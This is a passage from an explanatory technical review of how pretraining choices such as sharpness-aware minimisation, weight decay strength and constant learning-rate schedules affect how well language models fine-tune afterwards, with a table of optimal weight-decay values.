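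Watts and colleagues reduced sensitivity with sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and then applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method to train it on another 50 billion. When they fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, it lost 31% less of its earlier performance than a model with standard training. The method did not reduce this loss when they fine-tuned on music data.

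### Weight decay and constant learning rates

Larger models provide some evidence that pretraining settings affect later learning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks. The strength of weight decay, λ, is usually 0.1, which shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step at a learning rate of 0.001.

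| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The conflict is clearest in the last row, where raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but noticeably improved the fine-tuned model.

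Raising weight decay to a λ of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the attention heads' combined query and key weights, but left their combined value and output weights close to full rank. Han and colleagues suggest that the lower rank keeps the model from fitting noise in the pretraining data. The link between low effective rank and loss of plasticity concerns a layer's activations, not its weights, so this result does not contradict it.

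Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean how well a model performs after fine-tuning, not whether that ability declines during pretraining. Their longest run used 140 tokens per parameter, while the onset law predicts a decline at about 1,800 for a model of that size. The results therefore show that stronger weight decay produces a better starting point for fine-tuning, but not that it prevents or delays the later loss. The models in the eight-language experiment all used a λ of 0.1, and a higher value might change when their decline begins.

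The learning-rate schedule has a similar effect. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained at a constant learning rate with models whose rate fell towards the end. At eight billion parameters, the constant-rate model had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative, but its average score after fine-tuning was 1.1 points higher. At one billion parameters, its score was 0.3 points higher. The constant-rate models also ended in flatter regions of the loss, as the sensitivity explanation predicts.

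Yano and colleagues also trained one-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, slightly past the onset that the law predicts. The model trained with a constant learning rate was still 0.7 points better after fine-tuning. Both schedules were the same length, so the comparison does not show whether either model would have fine-tuned better if pretraining had stopped earlier.
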